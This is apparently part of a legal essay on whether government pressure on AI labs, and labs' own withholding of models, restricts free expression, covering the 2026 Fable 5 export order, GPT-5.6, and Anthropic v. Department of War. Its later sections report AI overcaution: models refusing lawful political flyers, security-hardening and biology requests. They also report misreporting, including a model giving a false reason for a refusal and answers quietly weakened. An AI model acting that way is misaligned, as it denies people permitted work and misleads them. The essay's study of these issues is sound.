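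*AOSI* does not settle the matter, because it does not apply to foreigners living in the United States, such as those among Anthropic's own researchers, and because Americans have their own interest in speaking to people abroad. The Ninth Circuit protected that interest in *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), which struck down federal rules for certifying documentaries for export. *Bullfrog* would help Anthropic only if the models' answers are Anthropic's speech, but it might help a company like Legion, whose American and Canadian staff used the model to work together.

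Americans who used Fable 5 alone at home lost it only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from the users the order covered. The government could argue that cutting them off was Anthropic's choice, or at least that separating users was Anthropic's engineering problem. A similar argument failed in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), where the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sending indecent material to minors online. Websites had no practical way to check ages at the time, so the ban would have kept much lawful speech from adults. Anthropic was in much the same position, with a few hours to comply and criminal penalties for mistakes.

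Officials may also never have wanted Americans to keep access. Sacks said they had asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and the caller at 1 p.m. reportedly wanted both models taken down. Nationality seems to have become an issue only with the letter, because export law concerns foreigners. A court might not examine that motive, but the two demands make it harder to treat the worldwide shutdown as an accident.

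The *Reno* argument may not be available against a future order. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship. Once a company can sort its users by citizenship, an order that reaches only foreigners abroad would be far easier to defend, much as age checks became easier to defend once the technology existed.

### The encryption comparison and the case for the order

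In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) make the Electronic Frontier Foundation's case against the order. They compare it to the encryption controls of the 1990s, when the government also used export licenses to restrict software that people needed to secure their computers. They argue that free expression requires access to such tools, that export controls are easy to abuse, and that officials had imposed these without clear or fair standards. They add that depriving defenders of the best model gives attackers with slightly weaker models time to catch up.

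The parallel is closest on procedure. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999 partly because the encryption rules gave officials too much discretion and provided too little court oversight, and Lutnick's letter had the same defects. The parallel is weaker on speech, because Bernstein wanted to publish source code that other cryptographers would read, whereas Anthropic kept its code and weights secret and sold the use of them. EFF relies on the slogan "code is speech", but the better argument for Fable 5's users concerns the words they received, and *Bernstein* contains little about those. The post also understates the danger by suggesting that Mythos was at most a modest improvement. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

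The best defense of the order starts with that ability. The government was worried about break-ins, which are not speech, and the Second Circuit let a law keep Corley's program offline for a similar reason. Cremean (2025), a law student writing before the order, argues that courts defer to the government's export decisions. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive. She argues that when officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it is cautious to stop the export at once and judge the technical merits later. The shutdown lasted 18 days, users still had Anthropic's other models, and the government eased the controls in stages.

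This argument would be strong under intermediate scrutiny if Sacks described the facts correctly. On Anthropic's account, the order achieved very little, because an attacker could have got the same help from a model that stayed online. The government would need to show a judge why Fable 5 was different, and Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

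Loveless's principle also depends on someone judging the merits later. When a court freezes a publication for a few days, it does so to hear both sides and rule. Lutnick's letter set no hearing, and the company then held private talks with the officials who had ordered the shutdown.

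## When does government pressure on a lab become censorship?

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's models offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. Officials often make such requests of companies, and the First Amendment allows them to, but it prohibits officials from using threats to make a private company suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban themselves. Courts have distinguished requests from threats mostly in cases about books, insurance and social media.

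### How courts tell a request from a threat

In 1956, Rhode Island created a commission to "encourage morality in youth". The commission sent distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for readers under 18, including *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. It could not ban a book or fine anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Max Silverstein, a wholesaler, received at least 35 of these notices. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done about the list, and Silverstein returned his unsold copies to the publishers.

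In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for four publishers who had sued over the commission's notices. Rhode Island said the commission only gave advice. The Court answered that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and it treated the notices as a system of prior restraint even though nobody had ordered anything. The often-quoted "heavy presumption" against prior restraints comes from this case. The Court still allowed police to talk privately with a distributor who wanted help obeying the law.

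*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that her agency would be less interested in certain violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Vullo was free to criticize the NRA and urge companies to drop it, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish its advocacy. Lower courts weigh four factors, none decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, her authority over the recipient, whether the recipient took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

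The NRA gained little from its victory, because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages. The court found that the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

Users have a harder time challenging government pressure in court than the company or speaker whom officials target. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them, six to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that an official would probably cause a platform to restrict at least one of them. This was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started removing some before officials contacted them.

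The *Murthy* plaintiffs also claimed a right to read what other people would have posted. The Court replied that a listener needs "a concrete, specific connection to the speaker". That requirement makes it harder to use *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, to challenge government pressure on an AI lab. A paying customer of OpenAI has a closer connection to its models than a member of the public who might have tried one. But because labs also hold models back for their own reasons, the customer would still have to prove that the lab would have released the model without the pressure.

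### What the June 2 order says

President Trump signed Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) ten days before the letter to Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The signed version tells agencies to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers can do the following:

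1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other "trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

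The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access, so a developer could follow it exactly and still keep the public waiting for months.

The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models. Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That may be too optimistic about informal arrangements, since courts can stop only what someone challenges. The disclaimer applies only to its own section, and the order leaves every agency's existing powers intact, including the export powers that Lutnick used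 on June 12. A standard closing clause says that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer could not sue simply because officials had ignored the disclaimer.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6's launch on June 26. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company acted under pressure from the administration. The same day, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later called the finished framework voluntary "in name only". The two think tanks agree on this even though the Center for American Progress is on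 the left and the Foundation for American Innovation is generally friendly to the technology industry.

The two June episodes are weaker evidence about the framework than these critics suggest. Lutnick relied on export law, and officials did not finish the framework until the end of July, a month after OpenAI's announcement. The episodes do show the circumstances in which a lab would decide whether to volunteer, since by late June every lab knew that the Commerce Department could shut down a model in an afternoon.

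Under a licensing system, a person needs permission to do something, and the law punishes anyone who does it without permission. The first part seems to have been present with GPT-5.6, since customers needed government clearance, but nobody outside has shown that the second was. The government was acting as a licensor if officials had told OpenAI that launching the model to everyone on June 26 would bring a letter like Anthropic's, but not if OpenAI risked only their annoyance.

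Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, more readily accepts the order's stated terms. It calls the framework a middle ground in which companies choose whether to take part, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already given models to a Commerce Department center for security testing. That history makes it plausible that some labs welcome the review, but letting the government test a model is a much smaller concession than letting it approve the model's customers.

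The James Madison Institute worries instead about what officials might ask for next. A government that can block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, and officials who start by demanding safeguards against hacking could later make demands about what the model says on politics. There is no public evidence that this has happened under the framework. The danger is still a good reason for written limits on what officials may ask about, because a lab that wants its model cleared has little reason to complain about one extra condition.

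### The records

The administration has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists some questions that outsiders could not answer in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Allen (2026) explains the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writing that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides narrowed the request in September. The government then declined to produce key documents despite their agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration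 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came in a letter of October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the attached index, which covers 60 pages:

- **The framework.** It is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld all of it, citing national security, a 2015 cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal advice.
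- **Messages to labs.** There are 28 of these, dated from June 25 to September 17, and they identify the partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists.
- **A draft executive order.** This is the only record the government offered in answer to the question of what legal authority the framework rests on. It dates from May 24, before Trump signed the final order.

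As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold these records.

The index shows that officials kept clearing named customers for nearly three months, before and after they finished the framework, so GPT-5.6 was probably not an isolated emergency. But if the names came from the labs' own customer lists, officials may mostly have approved customers the labs had proposed. The messages alone might not show whether officials turned anyone down.

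The government has a reasonable case for keeping customer lists private, since thieves would want a list of the companies that hold a powerful hacking tool. Its case for keeping the entire framework secret seems weaker. A company can't easily judge its choices under a program whose terms only participants may see, and if those terms let a lab leave without penalty, publishing them would answer most of the critics. The secrecy would also make any later lawsuit harder. The judges in *Bantam Books* could read the commission's notices, but a customer who wanted to prove that officials had threatened OpenAI would have to begin without the documents most likely to show it.

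### Retaliation in *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Coercion is a threat meant to change what somebody does next, and courts test it differently from retaliation, which is punishment for something a person has already said. The leading AI case began when the government demanded that a lab withhold less, the opposite of the demand to OpenAI.

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't,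 he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3, under a statute that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems.

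Anthropic sued on March 9, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all three measures. In her opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The injunction left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

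On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including the First Amendment one. To show retaliation, a company has to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. The department argued that a contract dispute involves no speech, but Lin cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt to treat pressure on business relationships as unrelated to expression. The evidence of motive was unusually direct, because an internal memo complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

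The main difficulty, which Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) raised in March, is that Anthropic both refused a contract term and publicly criticized the department, and only the criticism is plainly speech. Lin answered that the restrictions had caused no trouble in two years, and that a senior official wrote to Amodei on March 4 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department also conceded that it would still have worried about tampering even if Anthropic had accepted its terms.

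Her answer is good but incomplete. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract term, which suggests that a quiet refusal might also have brought some punishment, although the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then. The February 24 meeting looks more like the kind of coercion in *Bantam Books*, with a demand, a deadline and a penalty. But to win on that theory, Anthropic would have needed to show that its limits on Claude's use were themselves expression. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with FIRE, the Cato Institute and others, argued that a developer's design choices are speech. Lin did not have to decide that, and she also left open whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint.

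Anthropic had to challenge a second designation, made under a 2018 procurement law, directly in the D.C. Circuit, and it lost. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on September 25 the court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's conclusion that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute "or the Constitution".

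The two courts reviewed different measures under different statutes, so both results can stand for now. The department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. But the judges disagreed about how far to trust the department's account of its motives. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had also appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit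 ruled.

### What officials may ask for

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers had also told Lin at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department has special reason for caution. These are respectable reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but they don't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work such as payroll.

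The government has a stronger case when it only warns a lab and asks it to wait. Officials may know of a threat that the lab does not, and everyone would be less safe if the First Amendment stopped them from mentioning it. Newspapers have dealt with such requests for decades. *The New York Times* held a story about warrantless wiretapping for about a year at the Bush White House's request, then published it in December 2005 over the administration's objections. Many people criticized the newspaper for agreeing to the delay, but few would call it a prior restraint.

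A short voluntary delay may also restrict less speech than a statute. It affects one model for a few weeks, whereas a licensing law could cover every developer for years, including university labs that officials would never have contacted. A lab that agrees to wait can also change its mind. But a statute has public terms and a defendant to sue, which an informal delay may lack. The informal delay is preferable only while it is short and the lab is free to end it.

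### When a request becomes a restraint

Three facts matter most: whether officials made a threat, whether they had the power to carry it out, and whether the lab had a practical way to refuse. The third is not strictly a legal requirement. *Vullo* forbids officials to attempt coercion, so a threat can be unlawful even if the lab ignores it. But the threat keeps the model from the public only if the lab gives in.

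No threat to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 has become public. A court would not require an explicit one, because the Rhode Island commission also worded its requests politely, and it would probably consider what had just happened to Anthropic. Lin thought the February measures were meant to make a public example of Anthropic, and a public example works by frightening other companies. Still, a request cannot count as censorship just because the lab knows the government has acted harshly before, or officials could never again make a lawful request of any AI company.

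The power of the White House offices that approached OpenAI to carry out a threat is much easier to show. They do not issue export licenses, but the president can direct the department that does, and the Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either. Because export decisions are so hard to challenge, a request from this government is more intimidating than the same request from an agency that had to go to court first.

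Whether OpenAI could practically refuse depends on what it stood to lose. *The New York Times* could publish its wiretapping story and expect to keep publishing. A lab that defied the White House would have risked losing its newest model at launch, and perhaps its government contracts. In the February dispute, Anthropic refused and estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

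A customer the government declined to clear for GPT-5.6 would have had a better case than the users in *Murthy*. OpenAI had said publicly that the government was vetting its customers, so the customer would not have had to guess why the company said no. But the customer would have needed a ruling before the delay ended, since a judge is unlikely to issue an order about a restriction that is over, and the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation. OpenAI could have sued more easily than a customer, but it had more to lose by suing.

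Much therefore depends on what officials told OpenAI. If they said that a Commerce Department letter would follow a full launch, the delay was a prior restraint under *Bantam Books*, assuming the First Amendment covers access to a model's answers. If they described a security problem, asked for a delay of a few weeks and made clear that OpenAI could refuse, the company delayed voluntarily.

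## Does a lab's own decision to withhold a model restrict free expression?

Whatever officials told OpenAI about GPT-5.6, labs make many similar decisions without hearing from anyone in government. They choose who may use a model, when, and which questions it will answer. These choices probably affect far more conversations than the Commerce Department's June order did.

### The law protects the lab more than the user

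New York State requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and New York City had picked a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's. According to FIRE's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film criticizing the nonprofit, to be shown on its channels. They later sued, claiming the nonprofit had restricted their access to the channels because of the film's content.

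In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. Constitutional Law Reporter quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasoning that a private body opening its property to other people's speech "is not transformed by that fact alone into a state actor". Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city had simply handed its responsibility to the nonprofit.

An AI lab is more clearly a private actor than the nonprofit was. No government chose Anthropic to run a public forum, and no law makes it serve everyone who asks. A private company can still count as a state actor if officials compel its decision or make that decision jointly with the company.

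The lab may even have a First Amendment right to withhold. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized, and *Moody* applied similar reasoning to social media feeds. A law that forced ChatGPT to write campaign material for anyone who asked would probably meet the same objection. But if model weights are not speech, as Rozenshtein argues, a lab has no First Amendment right to keep them secret and would have to rely on trade-secret and property law.

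A lab's decision to withhold a model may narrow what people can say and learn even if it is legal. A chain that sold nine of every ten books could keep a novel from most readers by refusing to stock it, without breaking any law. Whether withholding a model has a similar effect depends on what the lab holds back and how easily people can get it elsewhere.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version in February 2019 and following with larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy. The nine-month delay did the public little harm, since people could read the paper and use the smaller versions throughout. The main harm was that outsiders could not test whether the full model was as dangerous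 as OpenAI feared.

In April 2026, Anthropic went further and gave its most capable model only to a group of technology companies, through Project Glasswing (InfoQ (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*). The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was reasonable because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

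Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before done this for a model it was not selling, and that it announced no plans for a commercial release. Without access to the model, the public could not check any of the description's claims.

The head start has since become more lasting. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, but the *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the later Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small set of vetted organizations. Since Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, Anthropic is now withholding a set of abilities from most people more than a model.

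A lab's decision to withhold a model can also give officials an argument for restricting the lab further. EFF, which opposed the June order, complains that Anthropic had fed public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release. The complaint seems a little unfair if Anthropic believed what it said, but a lab that has called its own model dangerous will find it harder to persuade a judge that the government overreacted.

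### Vetted users and blocked subjects

Labs have built programs for vetted users as a middle option between closed and open models. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese-language report on complaints about Fable 5, names two, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Security professionals apply, and those the company approves can use its models with fewer restrictions.

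Everyone else got the stricter version. Researchers reported that Fable 5 refused to help read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who has long worked in security, said that asking for secure code could trigger the safeguards, which then passed the conversation to a weaker model. But he preferred that Anthropic start with strict rules rather than loose ones, and he expected the company to adjust them.

If a government agency ran such a program, *Lakewood* and *Freedman* might require clear standards and prompt decisions. A company doesn't have to meet these requirements, and can turn down a student or an independent researcher without giving a reason.

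Anthropic restricted biology even more broadly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that at launch the company blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 and sent them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said its tests had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". But legitimate research can look much like weapons work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its filter and said that this had cut the number of biology questions sent to the older model by about 85 percent.

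### How often models refuse lawful requests

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes ordinary refusals from censorship, which it defines as refusals tied to suppressing politically sensitive content. The distinction is sensible but hard for outside researchers to apply, because counting refusals doesn't show what caused them.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in 2026. In March of that year, its researchers gave ten models from six companies seven requests about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the whole government, in ten countries or territories. They repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

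Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused these 14 percent of the time when they were about places that tolerate criticism of the authorities, such as Japan and the United States, and 34 percent of the time when they were about places that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. All the requests came from an Australian internet address, so users in a country with free political debate were refused more often when they asked for criticism of a repressive government.

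The models differed a great deal. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent for the permissive places and 59 percent for the restrictive ones. It wrote all five flyers against President Trump and none against President Xi. (The report's separate figures for Taiwan seem to have some Google and DeepSeek models mixed up, so its numbers for those companies need more caution.)

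The models declined to give political opinions equally often for both groups, at 41 percent, so a general reluctance to discuss politics doesn't explain the gap. They may have picked up the pattern from their training data, or their developers may have wanted to protect protesters in dangerous places. The Oversight Board says it cannot tell. Its main result also rests on two English prompts, which it sent to the underlying models rather than to the apps most people use.

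The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested a wider range of subjects, giving eight models 64 prompts each on lawful but contested questions such as reproductive rights and the legacy of colonialism. Every model except Alibaba's answered at least 73 percent of the prompts, and those from xAI, Google and Meta answered more than 90 percent. Refusals had fallen since a similar exercise in 2024. Most of the models were more likely to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case.

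That last result fits the Oversight Board's finding that most of the models it tested refused flyers more often than limericks. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of a request at a time and found a sharper version of this pattern. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse the same request when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused to help organize people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even if the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Chinese rules require companies to restrict such content, so these refusals are not purely private choices. But it is worrying that in all three studies, models were most reluctant to help with text that somebody might use in public.

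Security work is the other area with good data. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of all the requests and 43.8 percent of those about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. When the researchers removed the statements of permission, the 21.8 percent rate fell to 13.7 percent.

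That study tested models from 2024 and counted vague advice as a refusal, so its exact rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. But the complaints about Fable 5 suggest that the problem has continued since then.

Counting refusals can also understate what users lose, because a model can appear to comply without doing the task. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text and found that newer ones such as GPT-5 increasingly did this. Users who would try another model after a refusal may not know to do so when an answer is weakened without notice.

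### Companies as governors

Legal scholars developed many of their ideas about private content governance while studying social media. For *The New Governors* (2018), Kate Klonick interviewed people who had built the moderation systems at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. She described these companies as private governors of speech, with written rules, staff trained to apply them, and ways of changing them when users or the press objected. The companies believed in American ideas of free speech and felt some responsibility to the public, but they also needed to keep users from leaving.

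Labs now govern in much the same way. They publish usage policies, build filters to enforce them, and loosen the filters when customers complain, as Anthropic did with its biology filters.

Jack Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) describes speech regulation as a triangle of states, companies and speakers. In the older picture, governments regulated speakers directly. Now a state can also control speakers by pressuring the companies they depend on, and those companies govern speakers by their own rules as well. Balkin warned that state pressure can produce a digital form of prior restraint, since a company that fears trouble will block speech that no judge has found unlawful. The triangle explains why a model's refusal to mock the king of Thailand is hard to interpret, since the refusal looks the same to the user whether it came from Thai law, a developer's caution or an accident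 of training.

Evelyn Douek, in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), argues that critics spend too much effort on whether a platform decided one post correctly. A platform makes millions of decisions, and the choices that matter most come earlier, when it designs the system and decides which mistakes it would rather make. Anthropic made such a choice with Fable 5's biology filter, knowingly accepting many wrongly blocked questions at launch. Rewriting the filter's rules removed most of the blocking in a few weeks, while reviewing one person's question about a lab result would have corrected only one mistake.

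### Removing a post and declining to help

The comparison with platforms has limits. A platform that deletes a post suppresses something a person has already said and cuts them off from an audience, but if a lab declines to draft a flyer, the user can still write, print and hand it out. In that respect the lab is closer to a speechwriter who turns down a client, which most people would not call censorship.

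The speechwriter analogy works best for tasks that people can do themselves. It works less well for a security researcher who wants to test whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims, because that research requires the model. It is also weaker for someone who can't easily write in the language of the country where they live.

In some ways a model's refusals reach further than a platform's removals. Liu and colleagues point out that platforms act on posts, whereas a model's restrictions apply to every request, including private tasks that moderators never saw, such as translating or organizing notes. Refusals are also harder to observe, because only the user sees them, while other people can find and count deleted posts. The Oversight Board notes that a bank's help desk, a writing app and a government service may all use the same model, so a restriction trained into it can affect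 all of them. If the developer has published the weights, each copy keeps the restriction until someone retrains it.

How much this matters depends heavily on competition. If Claude refuses to write someone a flyer, they can ask Grok. Switching models works for political writing, where the studies found models that rarely refuse, but not for abilities that only one or two labs have.

### A yardstick from human rights law

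Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom only by a clear law, for a legitimate aim such as national security, public health or the rights of others, and only as far as necessary. The covenant binds states, while the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding, say that companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address the harm they cause.

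The Future of Free Speech adapted the three tests to companies by treating a detailed published policy as the equivalent of a law. It found that, of the seven companies with hate speech rules, only Mistral clearly defined whom the rules protected, and none stated the legitimate aim behind them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did somewhat better on necessity, because they had published work on reducing needless refusals.

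The same tests give quite different results for the decisions described above:

| Decision | Clear public rule | Legitimate aim | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners | Anthropic announced the limit, but chose the partners itself | Yes, preventing attacks | Probably at first, less so as companies repair the flaws |
| Fable 5's first biology filter | Users could see that it blocked biology | Yes, preventing weapons | Doubtful for everyday questions |
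| Refusing flyers against some leaders | No, as the same model wrote flyers against others | Possibly the safety of protesters | Hard to defend for a user in Australia |
| Hidden limits on building rival models with Fable 5 | No | Depends on the reason, since protecting sales is not enough | Secrecy makes this hard to judge |

The last row refers to an episode in June 2026. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic had quietly hampered researchers using Fable 5 to build competing models, and reversed the policy within days of the launch.

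One fair objection is that this standard should not apply to companies at all, since they don't have the state's police power and their restrictions are also product decisions. If a lab could refuse requests only when strictly necessary, nobody could sell a tutor that helps only with homework. The Future of Free Speech accepts that narrow products may have strict limits, and admits that it is unclear how rules written for public speech apply to private chats. The standard seems most useful for general-purpose models from a handful of large labs, because so many other products depend on them.

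### What notice, reasons and appeal would mean

Labs should at least tell users when a safeguard has changed what they get. Being switched to a weaker model does little harm to users who know about it, but a researcher who doesn't know may publish a false conclusion about what the stronger model can do. Anthropic's hidden limit was therefore worse than an open ban on the same work would have been.

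The Oversight Board wants companies to say whether a refusal follows from a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure, and to name the country concerned. The model itself cannot reliably provide this information. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it gave the false explanation that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". A refusal by a separate filter is easier to explain because the company knows which rule the filter enforces. A refusal that emerged from training may have no reason that anyone could look up, and in that case an honest company would say so in its notice. Precise explanations also have a drawback, because attackers can use them to work out what to change.

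Few users would wait a week to appeal an everyday refusal when they can usually rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Individual appeals make more sense when a lab suspends an account, which several companies already let users contest, or rejects someone from a vetted program. For everyday refusals, Douek's approach suggests something closer to an audit. The lab would collect complaints, publish how often each filter blocks harmless requests, and let outsiders check the figures.

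### When labs withhold together

Competition is the main protection for users whom one lab turns away, but an agreement among the labs could remove it. In the 1940s, the Associated Press (AP) barred its member newspapers from selling news to outsiders and let them make it harder for local competitors to join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the AP argued that applying antitrust law to a news service violated freedom of the press. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution protects freedom to publish but not "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing."

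A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, tests how far such limits reach in AI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They say the labs agreed to slow down, mainly on September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging cooperation on a slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and object only to an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

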